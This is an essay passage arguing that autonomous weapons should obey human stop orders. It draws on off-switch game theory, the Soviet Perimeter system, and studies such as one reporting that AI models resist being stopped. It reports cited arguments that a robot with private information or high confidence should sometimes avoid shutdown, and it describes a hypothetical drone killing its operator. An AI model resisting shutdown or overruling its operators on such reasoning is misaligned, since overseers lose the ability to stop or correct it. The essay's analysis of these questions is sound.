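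*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It describes a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a hospital. The vehicle's commander lets it lengthen the trip by up to 5 percent without asking. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives.

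Nobody had told the vehicle to stop when it exceeded its limit, and Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to keep ultimate authority. The example also suits an ambulance better than a weapon. If an attack drone went 7 percent beyond its permitted area and hit a bus, later approval or disapproval could not undo the harm to the passengers.

### Dangerous, false and late orders

Obeying a late order can do more harm than finishing the attack. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites three requirements from Carey and Everitt for shutting down AI systems in general: the system should shut down when asked, people should know enough to ask when it would help, and shutting down should not cause harm. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, similarly calls for a stop button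 that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

Suppose a drone is 100 meters from a truck and two seconds from impact when a human orders it to stop. In the earlier example, the drone needed three seconds to receive an order and turn far enough away. If this one obeys, it may turn only far enough to hit the house next door.

But planners can foresee most of this. They can set a cutoff three seconds before impact, after which the drone no longer responds to a stop order, and show the operator a countdown. The operator then knows exactly when it will be too late to stop the drone, and people have chosen that point openly before the attack. If the danger comes from what the weapon would hit when it crashes, or from what it would release, such as plutonium, planners can also choose a safer place for it to come down. None of this requires the drone to decide whether it should obey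 a particular order.

A stop order may also be false, which is why Thomas Power objected to a recall mechanism for nuclear missiles. Software has the same problem. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven recent AI models always accepted being stopped, and that the models most obedient to genuine requests were the easiest to stop with false ones. Authenticating stop orders is a better response to this problem than letting weapons disobey them.

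Coercion is harder to deal with. An operator with a gun to their head can send a genuine order. A weapon has no good way to detect this, and if it disregarded every order that seemed out of character, it would disregard many honest ones, since people usually call off an attack because something unexpected has happened. An army can limit the damage by giving each operator authority over only a few weapons, so that capturing one operator would let the enemy stop only a few attacks.

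In air defense, people have little time to act. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly but can switch it to automatic when there are too many incoming threats for a person to track. The US Navy has used the Phalanx to protect ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Deveraux calls this sort of protection a generally accepted necessity.

A crew can't approve every shot, but this supports only letting a weapon fire without permission, not letting it fire after an order to stop. If the crew has no time to say stop, there is no order to disregard. The same reasoning answers the air-defense objection, raised at the UN, to a duty to intervene.

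A mistaken stop order during a salvo could still be disastrous, so it helps if the order can apply to one target and leave the rest of the defense running. Patriot's "engage hold" already does this before launch.

### Perimeter

The most extreme argument for letting a machine carry on comes from nuclear deterrence. An enemy might attack if it believed it could prevent retaliation by killing a country's leaders first. Automatic retaliation would remove that incentive.

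The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this situation. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to switch it on during a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it tried to contact the country's leaders.

According to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Perimeter stayed dormant if its links to the Soviet General Staff still worked. If it received no signal, it bypassed the normal chain of command and left the launch decision to a fairly junior officer in a bunker.

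Sources disagree about how automatic the Soviet system was. The more common account includes the officer in the bunker, but *The Dead Hand* (2009) notes that interviews with former Soviet officials raised the possibility of a fully automatic system. Some of those officials doubted its reliability or questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

On that account, Perimeter was not a weapon that disregarded a stop order. The leaders could keep it dormant by being reachable, and the officer could decline to launch. It was a rule for what to do when the leaders could not be reached, much like the rule for a drone that has lost its link.

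Perimeter may even have given people more time to decide. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a game developer's blog post, quotes a Wired article in which two people with knowledge of the system, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said its purpose was to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether a warning was real. The system's secrecy fits this explanation, because a secret system can't do much to deter an enemy. Bruce Blair revealed the first details only in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

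Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the main American case for an automated response in 2019. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argue that the time available to respond to an attack is shrinking, and that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The system would have "predetermined response decisions", according to a passage quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). They renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), arguing that nobody knows whether the present system would let a president decide accurately and in time.

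A reply on the defense website War on the Rocks called an automated nuclear system "a recipe for disaster" and accused its proponents of overestimating what automation could do. Writing about Perimeter, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that a fully integrated system of this type could turn a single accident into a nuclear war. Another War on the Rocks article suggested that a country could use automated nuclear systems to support aggression as well as defense.

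Even if Lowther and McGiffin are right about time, deterrence gives little support to a system that disregards living leaders. Retaliation has to be credible when the leaders are dead, but leaders who are alive and say stop have most likely learned that the alarm is false or want to end the war. A system nobody can cancel would probably prevent an enemy from frightening living leaders into backing down, but it would also remove the country's last chance to correct a false alarm.

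### The off-switch game

The remaining argument is that the person giving the order may be wrong more often than the machine. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the best theoretical support for this. It shows that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they really want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders.

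Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action. It wants the result to be as good as possible for a particular human, but it isn't sure how good the action would be. It has three choices:

1. It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it.
2. It can announce the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off.
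3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot is considering an attack on a target that has a 0.8 probability of being a military truck and a 0.2 probability of being a bus. Attacking the truck is worth +10, and attacking the bus is worth −20. If the robot acts alone, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it defers to a perfect human, who allows every good attack and stops every bad one, the average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by letting the human switch it off, even though it is fairly confident that the target is a truck and its only goals are the human's.

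Now suppose the human chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the attack is good or bad. The human then allows a share 1 − *e* of the good attacks and a share *e* of the bad ones. Deferring to the human is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting alone as long as *e* is below one third.

| Human error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
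| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 6.8 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 5 | 4 |
| One third | 4 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 |

The same threshold applies to a stop order that has already arrived. An order can be worth obeying even if it is as likely as not to be mistaken. If 80 of 100 attacks are good and 20 are bad, a human who errs 20 percent of the time will wrongly stop 16 good attacks and rightly stop 16 bad ones. Half of the stop orders are mistakes, but ignoring all 32 would gain 160 from the good attacks and lose 320 on the bad ones.

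How often the human can err before deferring becomes the worse choice depends on the robot's confidence. If it puts the probability that the attack is good at 95 percent, deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 10 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has reliable information about what it should do and the toddler has no idea.

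Later papers support this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is very sure what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

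For a weapon, the most serious problem is overconfidence. Suppose the robot estimates a 95 percent chance that an attack is good, but such attacks are good only 80 percent of the time, and the human errs 20 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 7.4, so it acts alone. In fact, acting alone is worth 4 and deferring is worth 5.6. The robot has overruled a person whose judgment would have improved the result, and it cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation.

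In 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton described a simulated drone that killed its operator for interfering, and the story spread widely as a report of a real test. The Air Force said that it had run no such simulation and that this was "a hypothetical thought experiment", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports that Hamilton also corrected himself, saying "we've never run that experiment", but still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it illustrates the problem that the off-switch game formalizes, in which a machine certain of its objective treats the person with the off switch as an obstacle.

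### Where the game fails in war

The game assumes that the robot is trying to do what the human wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls achieving this a difficult open problem. The game also has only one human, whereas an attack involves at least an operator, a commander and the people on the bus, whose interests differ, and perhaps an enemy trying to forge the order to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but in their model people err mostly when little is at stake. The crew of the Vincennes made its worst mistake when 290 lives were at stake. People under fire may well err more as the stakes rise, which would weaken the case for deferring to them.

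The argument for deference also assumes that the human and the robot have the same information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot with private information should sometimes avoid a shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. A drone whose camera shows rockets about to launch, for example, may have information its operator lacks. A limited ability to communicate can even make the best strategy less deferential, so a drone that sends its operator a short message won't necessarily have more reason to obey.

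In the game, stopping is worth 0 and waiting has no penalty. Both assumptions are reasonable for a drone that can circle above a parked truck, but if an interceptor stops, a missile may hit a city. If stopping is worth −15 instead of 0 and the other numbers stay the same, deferring is worth 5 − 21*e*, which beats acting alone only if the human errs less than about 5 percent of the time. Waiting further weakens the case for deferring, because a delayed interceptor may miss the missile.

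Finally, the robot learns about its objective only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Almost any autonomous weapon also gets information from its sensors.

Private information and the harm from stopping favor disobedience, but doubt about whether the machine shares the human's goals is a strong reason to keep the off switch. Milli and colleagues also examine what happens when a robot has the wrong idea of what people care about, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) are open to machines refusing orders, but in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* they add that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong too, and that people should then not accept the refusal.

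An army would also need to know both error rates before it let a weapon overrule its operator. Nobody has published them for stop orders in combat.

### Why a weapon should obey

The law of war restricts attacks and almost never requires one, so an order to stop is very unlikely to be illegal, while carrying on may be. A weapon also can't determine why an operator has ordered it to stop. The operator may want to save a munition for a better target, or may have just learned that the building is a school and the attack must end. If the weapon carries on in the second case, the operator can't fulfil the legal duty to cancel the attack.

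Horowitz argues that the commander who authorizes an autonomous mission is responsible for the force it uses. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) develops a version of this for situations in which nobody can intervene. She compares a commander's instructions to the medical directive patients write in case they become unable to decide for themselves. The commander would work through possible situations in simulations with lawyers and technical experts, then sign a document setting out what the weapon may do.

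Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often work poorly, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. Her analogy also supports obeying a stop order. Doctors consult a directive when the patient can't speak. If the patient is awake, understands the situation and refuses the treatment, doctors respect the refusal even if an older directive asked for the treatment. A commander who can still communicate with the weapon should have at least the same power to override earlier instructions.

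It would also be unfair to hold that commander responsible if the weapon carried on after the order to stop. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. A commander who sees the bus and orders a stop meets the first two, but loses the ability to act if the weapon carries on. The designers are still partly responsible for choosing to build it that way, but they did not know the circumstances of the attack.

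The case for letting a drone carry on after an order to stop is much weaker than the case for giving a soldier that discretion. Armies sometimes excuse soldiers who disobey, because a soldier can understand what the order was for and accept the consequences of ignoring it. A human gunner who keeps firing can at least explain the decision and face a court-martial, but nobody can punish a drone or hear its reasons in any comparable sense. Devitt notes that several philosophers limit moral responsibility to humans and possibly sentient machines.

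Drones that run the same software can also make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1 percent chance of attacking a bus. On average one will do so, whether the mistakes are independent or come from a shared fault that appears 1 percent of the time. But when a shared fault appears, all 100 drones attack buses. An operator who sees the first attack could save the other 99 buses if the drones obey a stop order. If the drones can reject orders they judge mistaken, the fault that makes a bus look like a truck also makes the stop order look mistaken.

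A weapon's failure to stop may be harder to notice when it is controlled by an agent built on a language model, because the agent interprets its instructions. Davidovic gives the example of an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", which would reorder its smaller goals without waiting for a person. An agent that interpreted "stop" as freely might end one part of an attack, continue another, and treat the order as obeyed. A stop order, unlike other instructions, should therefore leave no room for interpretation.

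People also know things that sensors can't detect, such as a ceasefire that has just begun. Devitt describes software that identifies cardboard cutouts of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. That figure measures how well the image matches what the software learned in training, so an enemy can fool the software with decoys, and the person saying stop may be the only one who knows the target is fake.

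A weapon may also have information its operator lacks, as Garber and colleagues show, but it can report that information and still obey the order to stop. If it reports the rockets beside the truck, the operator can reconsider. A circling drone should break off first and report afterwards, since the operator can order another attack later.

An interceptor above a city is the hardest case, because stopping it can't be undone. A commander could reasonably decide beforehand that, if there is time, the system should warn the operator where the incoming missile will land and prompt them to confirm the order to stop. If the operator confirms it, the interceptor should stop.
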